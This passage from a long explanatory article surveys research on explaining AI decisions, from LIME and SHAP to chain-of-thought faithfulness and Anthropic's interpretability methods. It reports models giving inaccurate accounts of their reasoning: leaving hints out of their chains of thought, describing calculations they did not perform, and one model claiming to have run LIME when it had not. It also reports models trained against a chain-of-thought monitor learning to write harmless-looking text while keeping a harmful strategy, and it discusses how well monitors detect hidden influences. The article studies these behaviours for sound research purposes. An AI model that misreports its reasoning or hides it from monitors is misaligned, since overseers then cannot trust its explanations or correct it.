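| Data | Feature behind the biased decisions | Hidden from LIME | Hidden from SHAP | Real decisions unchanged by the SHAP disguise |
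|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | race | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Loan applicants | gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

SHAP was harder to fool than LIME. Because its scores have to add up to a fixed total, it tends to spread the credit over several features when none clearly stands out. When the harmless rule used two features instead of one, race stayed out of first place for only 67% of defendants and 71% of communities. As the last column shows, the disguise for SHAP also altered up to a quarter of the decisions the biased rule would have made, while the disguise for LIME altered none.

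This experiment shows that a regulator can't rely on LIME or SHAP when the developer has a reason to cheat, though it doesn't show that they would mislead anyone about an honestly built model. Among real defendants, the classifier disguised against LIME still rated every African American, and nobody else, as high-risk. A simpler check, a table of its decisions by race, would have revealed this at once.

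### When two methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. One had two explanations that disagreed on whether a bankruptcy counted for or against granting a loan.

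Nearly all of them thought it was pointless to compare the scores themselves, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things. They cared more about which features came top, in what order and with what sign. The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest is

feature agreement = number of features in both top-k lists / k

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets, using models ranging from simple regression to deep networks, and found that the methods often disagreed. One of their measures was the share of listed features that two methods have in common. If each method lists five features and three appear on both lists, the agreement is 0.6.

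They then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the participant either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong, as the two sets of Shapley values show. But the data scientists used several methods as if they all answered the same question. The sample is small and dates from 2022, though the mathematics hasn't changed since. Rudin thinks a readable model would avoid the problem, because nobody would have to choose between competing approximations of it.

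### What the scores cannot show

Anyone who has an attribution score will probably want to use it to predict something, such as whether a slightly higher income would help an applicant. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that a large class of methods can be no better than random guessing at this kind of task. The theorem concerns methods with two properties:

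- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, such as the average prediction.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of those models' scores.

Many people consider these properties desirable. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), the preprint of the same work, names SHAP and integrated gradients as methods that have both.

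Suppose a model uses only one feature, income. Its baseline output is 0.4, and its output for one applicant is 0.7. Completeness requires income's score to be the difference, 0.3. Two models can both fit this description even if a small raise for the applicant would increase one model's output and decrease the other's. Income's score is 0.3 in both, so anyone who uses only the score to predict the effect of the raise must make the same prediction for both models and will be wrong about one of them. Linearity extends the argument to models that add up contributions from several features.

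The theorem also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to include such pairs, which is easily true of neural networks. It describes the worst case, so SHAP may still be a useful guide for models that behave smoothly, but users can't tell from the scores whether a particular model does.

A plain gradient, which is not a complete method, correctly gives the effect of a very small change. For larger changes, someone can pose a precise question and run the model repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer it. If a question needed 20,000 runs, that would be trivial for a small credit model, but with a commercial language model at one cent per run, it would cost $200 to answer one question about one output.

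### Attribution for language models

All of this is harder with language models. A prompt with only 100 tokens has about 10³⁰ possible subsets, too many to compute exact Shapley values. Deleting tokens also produces unfamiliar fragments of text, and the output may be a whole paragraph instead of one number. Researchers have nevertheless adapted the main methods to models that write long answers, according to Sun's thesis.

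Scores for single tokens can also miss the connection between tokens, even when that connection matters most. In Sun's example, a model checks a claim about someone called Rodney against a piece of evidence. The name's appearance in both matters, but a separate score for each "Rodney" does not show that the model matched them. Some newer methods therefore score pairs of tokens or pairs of longer phrases. Sun's thesis includes two frameworks for testing such scores, and Sun concludes that no single measure of quality is enough for every task.

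*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, June 2026) compared post-hoc methods with the models' own explanations. Entity resolution means deciding whether two records describe the same thing, such as whether two shop listings are for the same camera. The study tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets. None of these is a leading model any longer. Three datasets were new and synthetic, so the models could not have seen them in training.

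As explanations, the models output a score for each field or word along with their answer. The researchers tried three prompts: a plain one, one with a request for step-by-step reasoning, and one with ten worked examples. For comparison, they used two post-hoc scoring methods designed for this task, LEMON (a variant of LIME) and CERTA. CERTA copies values into one record from other records until the model's answer changes, and scores each field by how often changing it was necessary to change the answer.

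To measure faithfulness, Teofili and colleagues removed the features with the highest scores, increasing the share removed from 10% to 90%, and recorded the model's accuracy. If the scores are faithful, accuracy should drop sharply early on, so a smaller area under the accuracy curve is better. The area was consistently below 0.1 for post-hoc methods and between 0.13 and 0.32 for self-explanations. The smallest average gap was 0.048, between ChatGPT-5's step-by-step explanations and word-level LEMON.

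Self-explanations were also less stable. Claude's and Llama's rankings under different prompts often had a correlation between 0 and 0.5, where 1 means the same order. ChatGPT-5's correlation averaged about 0.6. With two of the three prompts, Claude's explanations were also much less faithful when its answer was wrong, which is when a user most needs them. The post-hoc methods were about equally faithful for right and wrong answers.

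This is good evidence that the post-hoc scores were better at identifying which features the answer depended on. But the comparison favours them, because they work by changing or removing features and recording the effect, much as the test does. This advantage is clearer in the results for counterfactuals, which are changes to the records that would reverse the model's answer. The models' own suggestions worked 63 to 81% of the time at the level of whole fields, while CERTA's always worked, which is unsurprising because it searches until the answer changes.

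The post-hoc methods were not very consistent either. When CERTA ranked fields both directly and by averaging the scores of the words in each field, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.15 for ChatGPT-5, 0.21 for Llama and 0.35 for Claude. A user could get different explanations of the same answer by choosing a different level of detail. The study covers a narrow task with a yes-or-no answer, so its results may not hold for essays or legal advice.

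Post-hoc methods need far more computation because they run the model again for every altered record. Teofili and colleagues propose a compromise called Ellmer, which uses self-explanations to decide which features are worth testing. Its explanations were nearly as faithful as those of the full post-hoc methods. They report up to a tenfold reduction in computation in the abstract, but a 10- to 100-fold reduction in the results section.

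Finally, the researchers asked the three models how they had arrived at their scores, collecting 20 replies from each. None of the models had run an attribution algorithm. Claude described an informal rule resembling LIME, in which fields that differ between the two records get positive scores, and said it had not run the full algorithm. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and gave the formulas, though some of its replies called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Llama described a different method from one record to the next.

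## Whether models report their own reasoning truthfully

ChatGPT-5's claim to have run LIME on pairs of records was a self-explanation, which comes after the answer and so can't have affected it. A chain of thought can help produce the answer, because the model writes it first and then takes it as input.

### Why neither text has to be faithful

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm long. Asked for the perimeter, a model typically writes that 25 + 144 = 169, that the third side is therefore 13 cm, and that the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm. Once the text contains "13", the model can use it in the final sum without working it out again.

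But a model may also write that the third side is 16 cm, add 13 cm anyway and get the right perimeter. The 13 must have come from a computation that the text doesn't show. Barez and colleagues also cite experiments in which models solved more problems when the text included meaningless filler, such as a row of dots. Part of the benefit of a chain of thought may therefore come from the extra computation each token allows, whatever the words mean.

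Some researchers attribute much of the inaccuracy in models' accounts of their reasoning to a mismatch between computation and text. A network runs many calculations in parallel, and several may lead to the same answer, while a text can follow only one at a time. Ordinary training does little to correct this, because it rewards the output, not whether the text matches the computation. Self-explanations have the same problem. The training data also contains an enormous number of explanations written by people, so a model may produce the explanation a person would give.

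### How Claude added 36 and 59

Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models, found a clear example. Using a method described in the next section, researchers traced the features that were active while the model added 36 and 59. Barez and colleagues report that some features worked like lookup-table entries for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and others handled the exact last digit. Combining a rough total in the nineties with a last digit of 5 gives 95.

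When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add it to 3 and 5.

This explanation justifies the answer, since anyone can follow it and get 95, but it is wrong about what the model did. Someone who used it to predict the model's mistakes would expect errors on sums that need a lot of carrying. But the model combines a rough total with an exact last digit, so it should instead fail when the rough total is too imprecise to decide between, say, 95 and 105.

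The example doesn't show that the model was lying, because it may have had no way to report the method it used. It is also a single case.

### The hint test

Tracing features takes a lot of work, so most of the evidence about how often models leave out real causes comes from a cheaper experiment. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and they check whether the chain of thought mentions it:

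mention rate = switched answers whose chain of thought mentions the hint / all answers that switched to the hinted option

If a hint changes 40 out of 100 answers, and the chain of thought mentions the hint in 10 of those 40 cases, the disclosure rate is 25%. The other 60 answers don't count, because there was no influence to mention.

Miles Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for a new question even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The chains of thought never mentioned the pattern and instead gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers.

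In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models for *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used six kinds of hint:

- a user's opinion
- an earlier answer attributed to the model
- a visual pattern in the worked examples
- an answer key in the question's metadata
- leaked grading code
- a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer

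According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25% of the cases where it mattered, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. In one example, a trigonometry problem came with the hint "the answer is 4". The model worked out that a cosine was 0.8, noted that 4/5 is 0.8, and concluded that the answer was 4.

As Young (2026) points out in *Lie to Me*, Chen and colleagues found that chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, although people may expect a longer chain of thought to reveal more of a model's reasons.

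Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, making 41,832 runs. The mention rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

Models were least likely to mention their own earlier answer (35.5%) or the user's opinion (53.9%), whereas Young had expected the lowest rates for metadata and grading code. The low rate for user opinions matters more in practice, because users often state opinions, while few prompts contain leaked grading code.

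The rates also depend heavily on who measures them. The table includes figures from an earlier study by James Chua and Owain Evans, as reported by Barez and colleagues.

| Study | Model | Mention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-V3 | 7% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
| Young | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% |

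DeepSeek-R1's rate of acknowledging hints was 39% in one study and 59% in another. The studies used differently worded hints and different judges, usually language models, to decide whether a text acknowledged the hint. When Young applied three ways of judging to the same 10,276 cases, the overall acknowledgment rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that stated a user's opinion, agreement between some of the judges was barely better than chance.

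So the 25% figure is not a fixed property of Claude. Comparisons within one study are more reliable. For instance, Chua and Evans's figures suggest that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, mentions hints far more often than DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that training.

It also matters which part of the output a person reads. Using a simple keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young thinks the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation is that the answers may leave out the hint because they are summaries. Either way, a user who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

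### What a missing mention proves

A chain of thought can leave out a hint and still be truthful, because models sometimes answer the same question differently on a second attempt. On a question with four options, a model that switched to another option at random would pick the hinted one a third of the time without being influenced by the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. Even when the hint did cause the switch, a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint may still describe part of the real process correctly.

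They ran the hint test on three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and it classed at least 80% of the relevant chains of thought as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to the same texts, including one that replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the text had mattered. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model's answer changed in roughly 20 to 40% of cases. The other two models mostly stayed below 20%.

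In another test, researchers train the model to forget one step of its reasoning, then check whether its answer changes. The standard is generous, because a whole chain of thought passes if forgetting any one of its steps changes the answer. For the smallest model, at least half of the chains of thought that the researchers could examine passed.

Zaman and Srivastava also gave the models more chances to mention the hint. They sampled many chains of thought for each question and calculated the probability that at least one out of *k* mentioned it. If *c* of the *n* samples that switched to the hinted answer mention the hint, the estimate for one question is

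faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples from *n*. With the professor's opinion and *k* = 16, this probability reached about 0.9 for one model, though it stayed below 0.5 for the other two. The researchers take the increase as a sign that many omissions are due to limited space.

That conclusion is too generous, because the chance of at least one mention rises with more attempts whenever a single attempt has any chance of mentioning the hint. If that chance were 13%, 16 attempts would include at least one mention about 90% of the time. But a user normally reads only one chain of thought, which would leave the hint out 87% of the time. Extra attempts hardly helped with hints in metadata or visual patterns.

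Their best argument comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the influence that passes through the text from the influence that bypasses it. Let P(*x*, *c*) be the probability of the hinted answer when the model receives prompt *x* and chain of thought *c*, and let *x*ₕ and *c*ₕ be the versions with the hint:

total effect = P(xₕ, cₕ) − P(x, c)

effect through the text = P(x, cₕ) − P(x, c)

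Suppose a hint raises the probability of the hinted answer from 10% to 90%. If researchers paste the chain of thought from the hinted run into the original prompt, which lacks the hint, and the probability is 60%, then 50 of the 80 points pass through the text. Zaman and Srivastava found that part of the hint's influence did pass through chains of thought that never mentioned it, so these texts helped determine the answer. A later conference version of their paper includes models trained to reason at length and again finds that many chains of thought that fail the hint test pass other tests.

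But a model's written reasoning can affect its answer without revealing what affected the reasoning. If a bank's model wrote an argument about a loan applicant's debts that was harsh because of the applicant's postcode, changing the argument might well change the decision, but the applicant would still not learn about the postcode. The dispute is partly about definitions, since Barez and colleagues count an explanation as faithful only if it discloses all the relevant causes. Whichever definition is used, an explanation that leaves out the decisive cause fails anyone checking the model for bias.

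### Reasoning that a model has to write down

The hints in these tests, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)", were simple enough for a model to use without writing out any reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suspected that the results would be different if a model had to write out its reasoning to use a hint. It tested this and published the results in August 2025 as *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (CoT stands for chain of thought).

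METR repeated Anthropic's test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got the same results, within the margin of error. It then made the test stricter by replacing the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems whose answers were whole numbers, which the model had almost no chance of guessing. It used only problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. If the model got one right after seeing a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue.

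There were 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was an email about a donkey that eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and has 8 inches left. The email said to add 4 to the original length, which was 11 inches, so the clue pointed to 15. METR also asked the models to solve the clues without a chain of thought, and counted a clue as requiring one if the model gave the right answer a probability of 1% or less.

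METR used two definitions of faithfulness. The strict one requires the model to acknowledge the clue in its text. The relaxed one also accepts text that shows every major step from the clue to the answer, regardless of where the model says those steps came from. In METR's example, a clue gives the answer as 7 + 8 × 2. A model that claims to have dreamed about multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23, fails the strict test but passes the relaxed one.

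Under the relaxed definition, METR found only three plausibly unfaithful runs among 21,272 with clues that required a chain of thought. Under the strict definition, models remained unreliable even with complex clues. The chains of thought therefore showed what the models had worked out much more reliably than where the problem had come from.

Chains of thought may still reveal enough for monitoring. METR gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the mathematics problem and the chain of thought, but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had used a clue. o3 detected 99.3% of the cases where the first model had used one, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the cases where it hadn't. Even when the clues were so easy that the first model could use them without writing out any reasoning, o3 detected about 99% of the cases.

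The false alarms would be a problem if models rarely used clues. If one run in 1,000 used a clue, a monitor with these error rates would raise about 38 false alarms for each real case. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on clues often enough to study, and that prompt may have made them mention clues more often.

Other work has found the same general pattern. Arav Dhoot repeated an experiment first run on Google's Gemini models, this time testing 11 models from six families. The models often followed simple hints without mentioning them, but when the hints required computation, they did so barely more often than the baseline rate.

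This result is reassuring about complicated plans, such as sabotage that takes many steps, because a model probably needs to write some of the steps down. It is less reassuring about biases, since a model can prefer one applicant to another without writing down any steps. The result may also stop holding if models learn to do more without writing.

### Predicting other answers from an explanation

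The hint test works only if the model follows hints, and Mayne and colleagues argue that such tests will become useless as models improve and stop doing so. The evidence for this is mixed. In Young's experiment, hints still changed 10,276 of about 36,000 answers, including answers from models released in late 2025 and early 2026. A test that doesn't depend on tricking the model would still be useful.

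Mayne and colleagues therefore measured how much a model's self-explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. They took 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets on topics such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. In most pairs, the cases were real records that differed in one or two details. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered yes-or-no questions about the cases and explained their answers. Five models, some of them among the 18, acted as observers.

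The size of the improvement depends on how much room there is for it, so the researchers divided the gain in accuracy by the largest possible gain:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers predict 80% of the answers without the explanation and 86% with it, the normalised gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%.

Explanations raised observers' accuracy for all 18 models, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. This is a normalised gain of 11 to 37%, so at the top of that range explanations corrected about a third of the observers' mistakes. They helped most with diabetes, where the normalised gain averaged 42.8%, and least with moral dilemmas, where it was 6.0%. Among the commercial models, larger ones were not clearly better.

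The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened in 5 to 15% of cases, most often with the smallest models and around 7% of the time with leading models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive straight on into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to drive on, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although its stated principle implied that it would drive on again.

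When models predicted a person's income, changes in the person's education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in race or sex made no difference. Because training discourages models from discussing race and sex, this suggests that many failures come from the difficulty of describing a complicated judgement rather than from avoiding an embarrassing one.

This is the best evidence that self-explanations are worth reading. But it is about averages, so a patient who reads one explanation can't tell whether that one is misleading. It also comes from yes-or-no questions about short descriptions, so we can infer little from it about essays or computer code.

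### Whether the tests are fair to self-explanations

Some researchers think that none of these tests is good enough. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of them borrow assumptions from older methods, and that these assumptions don't hold for language models. The tests change part of the input and attribute any change in the output to that edit. But a language model may give different answers to the same prompt, and removing a comma can change the output. Asking for an explanation can also affect the answer.

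Removing part of the input may also leave a model's prediction unchanged. For example, models sometimes still predict a review's sentiment after researchers remove every word that expresses it, presumably by relying on what they learned in training. Herrewijnen and colleagues admit that this could equally count against the explanation, because an explanation that attributed the prediction to those words would have been wrong.

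Their objections are good reasons to repeat each test and include controls, but not to give up on testing. Mayne and colleagues measured the effect of random variation by asking two models the same questions many times. For Qwen3-32B, inconsistent answers limited the normalised gain to 77.8%, and the measured gain was 35.6%. For a Gemma 3 model, the limit was 91.0% and the measured gain was 34.9%. Random variation therefore explains only part of the shortfall.

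Choosing between the tests is harder. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, ranked models' self-explanations by two published measures of faithfulness and found that the rankings could differ substantially. This is unsurprising, because different tests check different things. The hint test checks whether the text names a cause, the three-dots test whether the text matters, and the prediction test whether it is useful to an observer.

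Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather judge self-explanations by whether they help people make decisions, for instance by giving a doctor the evidence for and against a diagnosis. But they say nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still needs a way to measure faithfulness.

### Whether models know why they answered

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that models have no information about their own processing. If they are right, models' explanations of their reasoning are guesses, and better tests would only confirm this.

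This claim is probably too strong. While a model writes an explanation, its attention layers can draw on activations from earlier in the conversation, including those from when it answered. These activations may contain information about what affected the answer, but the model won't necessarily use it.

Mayne and colleagues tested for such an advantage by replacing each self-explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. If self-explanations were only plausible stories, the replacements should have been just as useful.

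| Model family | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations did better than those from other models in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Some of this advantage could come from the chain of thought, which only the model itself has access to. However, the Gemma models don't write one by default and still had an advantage, so the researchers see signs of introspection. The advantage is small, since explanations from a different model, without information about the first one's internal workings, gave about 90% of the benefit. Most of what observers learned was probably a sensible way to think about the case, which both models shared.

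A more direct test is to ask a model whether something added to a question changed its answer. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They added either a neutral word or a comment such as "My teacher believes the answer is A" to each question, and compared the models' answers with and without the addition. Before any special training, the correlation between the models' reports and the actual effects was between −0.01 and 0.11, where 0 is no better than guessing.

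The correlation rose to between 0.54 and 0.66 after the models were trained on labelled examples. The models may have learned to notice something about their own processing, or they may have learned which kinds of addition tend to change answers. A different model could learn the latter from the same examples, but Cheah and colleagues don't report a comparison with such a model.

### Training for faithful explanations

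Even when these models could correctly answer yes or no, they still left the influence out of their explanations, often writing that the word had no effect. Cheah and colleagues therefore tried rewarding the explanation itself. They recorded whether the addition changed the model's answer (*I* = 1 if it did, 0 if not) and whether the explanation mentioned it (*M* = 1 or 0):

reward = 1 if M = I, otherwise 0

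Half of the additions in the training data changed the answer and half didn't, so the model gains nothing by mentioning all of them or none of them.

After training, the correlation between influence and mention reached 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen when the addition was someone's opinion. If the two kinds of error are equally common, 0.664 corresponds to getting about 83 cases out of 100 right, compared with 50 for guessing. The training also worked on datasets that the models had not seen, with a correlation of up to 0.691. (The paper prints these same figures for the yes-or-no test, so some of them may be a copying error.)

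The researchers measured influence only once, before training. The models' decisions may have changed since then, so part of the improvement could come from decisions moving closer to the old labels rather than from better explanations. The explanations also became shorter, which makes a wrong mention less likely but gives users less information.

Other kinds of training can make a chain of thought less informative. Young reports that Chen and colleagues trained models in a way that increased their use of hints, but the chains of thought mentioned this use less than 2% of the time. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers set the reward using a monitor of the chain of thought. The models learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing the harmful strategy. Rewarding text for looking acceptable is therefore risky. Cheah and colleagues' reward is better because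 it depends on what changed the answer.

But the method requires someone to first think of an influence and insert it into the training questions. Llama's training on neutral words carried over slightly to other people's opinions, with a correlation of 0.178, but training on opinions did not carry over to neutral words in the same way. Qwen did not show the effect. So far, the method has mostly taught models to report the kinds of influence that researchers already knew how to test for.

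## Whether explanations from inside the network hold up under test

Researchers who study activations can change them and see what happens, so they don't have to trust a model's account of itself. But a large network is too complicated to follow directly, so most of their methods substitute something easier to read, such as a second network, a list of words or a written description. An account of the substitute may be wrong about the original network.

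### From Dallas to Austin

In March 2025 Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing in two papers, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The researchers first trained a transcoder, a network with a long list of learned features, as a readable replacement for the feed-forward layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Next they drew an attribution graph for a single prompt. The graph shows the features that were active and how much each one contributed to later ones:

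contribution of feature s to feature t = activation of s × strength of the connection from s to t

If a Texas feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to a feature for saying "Austin" has a strength of 0.5, it contributes 2 to that feature. These contributions add up correctly only because the researchers hold the original model's attention patterns fixed and correct for the replacement model's errors on that prompt.

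The graph is a hypothesis, so the last stage is to test it by intervening on the original network. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed a Texas feature becoming active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and activated a California feature instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* treats this test as the best standard available, because the result comes from the original model. If the replacement model misrepresented the original, it would tend to predict effects that did not appear. The test is not completely independent, because the researchers change features that belong to the replacement.

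The Dallas example is also one of the method's successes. Anthropic's researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each graph took a lot of human work. The method also produced the account of how Claude adds 36 and 59, and a circuit for unfamiliar names that the next section covers.

The graph's biggest omission is how attention patterns form. It holds these patterns fixed, so it can show that information moved from one token to another but not why the model attended to the first. In Gao and colleagues' quotation-mark circuit, an attention head had to find the opening mark, and a graph with fixed attention would not explain how it did so.

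### Words that a model is disposed to say

A newer method from Anthropic needs no replacement network. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later on. Their tool is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change, and this one records how much the final layer's activations would change if those in an earlier layer changed slightly:

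J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here *h*_ℓ,t stands for the activations at layer ℓ and token *t*, and *h*_final,t′ for those in the final layer at the same token or a later one. The researchers averaged over many tokens in 1,000 prompts. A pattern for "spider" might make the model output "eight" in one prompt and "web" in another. Averaging should cancel most of these special uses and leave the general tendency to output "spider".

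To read an activation, the researchers apply this table and then the model's own output step:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

"Norm" rescales the numbers, *W*_U gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out *J*_ℓ. Its results are similar near the end of the network but hard to interpret in earlier layers.

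The lens gives each token a direction in the model's activation space. The researchers call an activation part of the J-space if they can build it by adding a few of these directions, usually 25 at most. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, the J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations.

### Five properties of the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-space to the global workspace, a theory from neuroscience in which the brain's specialised processes share information through a small common channel. They tested for five properties that such a channel should have:

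- **Report.** The model silently chose a sport. When the researchers replaced the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", it said that it had chosen rugby.
- **Control.** They told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. It copied the sentence, and the lens showed "nine" and then "seven" in later layers.
- **Reasoning.** Asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers 8. When they replaced "spider" with "ant", it answered 6.
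- **Flexible use.** Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent.
- **Selectivity.** The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French". It then called the passage French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

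The overall success rates are less impressive than the examples. On 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, swapping that step produced the right new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The test of flexible use succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures occurred when the original concept was already weak in the lens before the swap. The model may do some of these computations outside the J-space, or the lens's direction for the concept may be slightly wrong.

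A swap can also succeed for the wrong reason. If the direction for "ant" contained some of the direction for "6", the swap would insert the answer directly. Swapping animals and swapping numbers should then take effect in the same layers. But swaps of the intermediate concept, such as the animal, took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had worked out the answer.

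In the best control, the researchers estimated each intermediate concept without the lens, using the model's average activations on prompts that implied it. They then split the estimate into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part typically held only 10 to 15% of the variation, yet swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the much larger outside part did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also stopped the concept's J-space directions from changing. This is good evidence that the model's answers to these questions depend heavily on the J-space.

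### What remains without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space during ordinary tasks. At each token, they removed the ten most active directions across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before. But with the widest band of layers, its accuracy on multi-step questions fell almost to zero. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5 running normally.

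Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working. This fits METR's finding that models reveal complicated reasoning in a chain of thought, since a model that writes down an intermediate result relies less on storing it internally.

The boundary between tasks that need the J-space and tasks that don't is less clear than the public summary suggests. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) says that recalling simple facts does not involve the J-space, but performance on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, also fell below Haiku's. The paper describes the unaffected tasks as "automatic" and suggests defining automatic tasks as those that don't need the J-space. Under that definition, the claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space is true by definition and is not a finding. The researchers acknowledge that they can't predict whether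 a new task will need it.

This limits what a developer can conclude from a harmless-looking readout. A harmful behaviour that training reinforced many times might become automatic and bypass the J-space. The lens also gives only single tokens, so a plan without a one-word name may not show up clearly. Even a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them.

### Two neuroscientists' objections

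In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, find the similarities striking but also list differences. Anthropic invited the commentary and ran further experiments partly in response to their questions. The commentary is useful expert criticism, though not a fully independent check.

One of Dehaene and Naccache's objections is that information should enter a workspace all at once or not at all. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by blending, in different proportions, the numbers that represent two countries in the network's input. Activations in the early layers changed gradually with the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, they settled close to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache still think this property "remains to be fully demonstrated".

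Another difference is capacity. About 25 directions are active in the J-space at once, while people can usually hold three or four items in working memory. However, several directions may belong to one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at a time, and only one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache are unsure whether the J-space's limits resemble those of people.

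The J-space also has no neurons of its own, because its directions use the same neurons as everything else in the network. Information passes through the layers in one direction, without the loops that sustain activity in the brain. The model can form a loop by writing a token and reading it back, but this loop is slower and carries less information.

One experiment based on their suggestions further supports the functional claim. The model read a passage that implied France without naming it, and had to either name the country or name a different one. Removing the direction for "France" from the early workspace layers barely affected the model's ability to name France. But when it had to name a different country, the removal made it wrongly name France about five times as often. This suggests that the model uses the early representation to hold back the obvious answer.

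### Descriptions written by a second model

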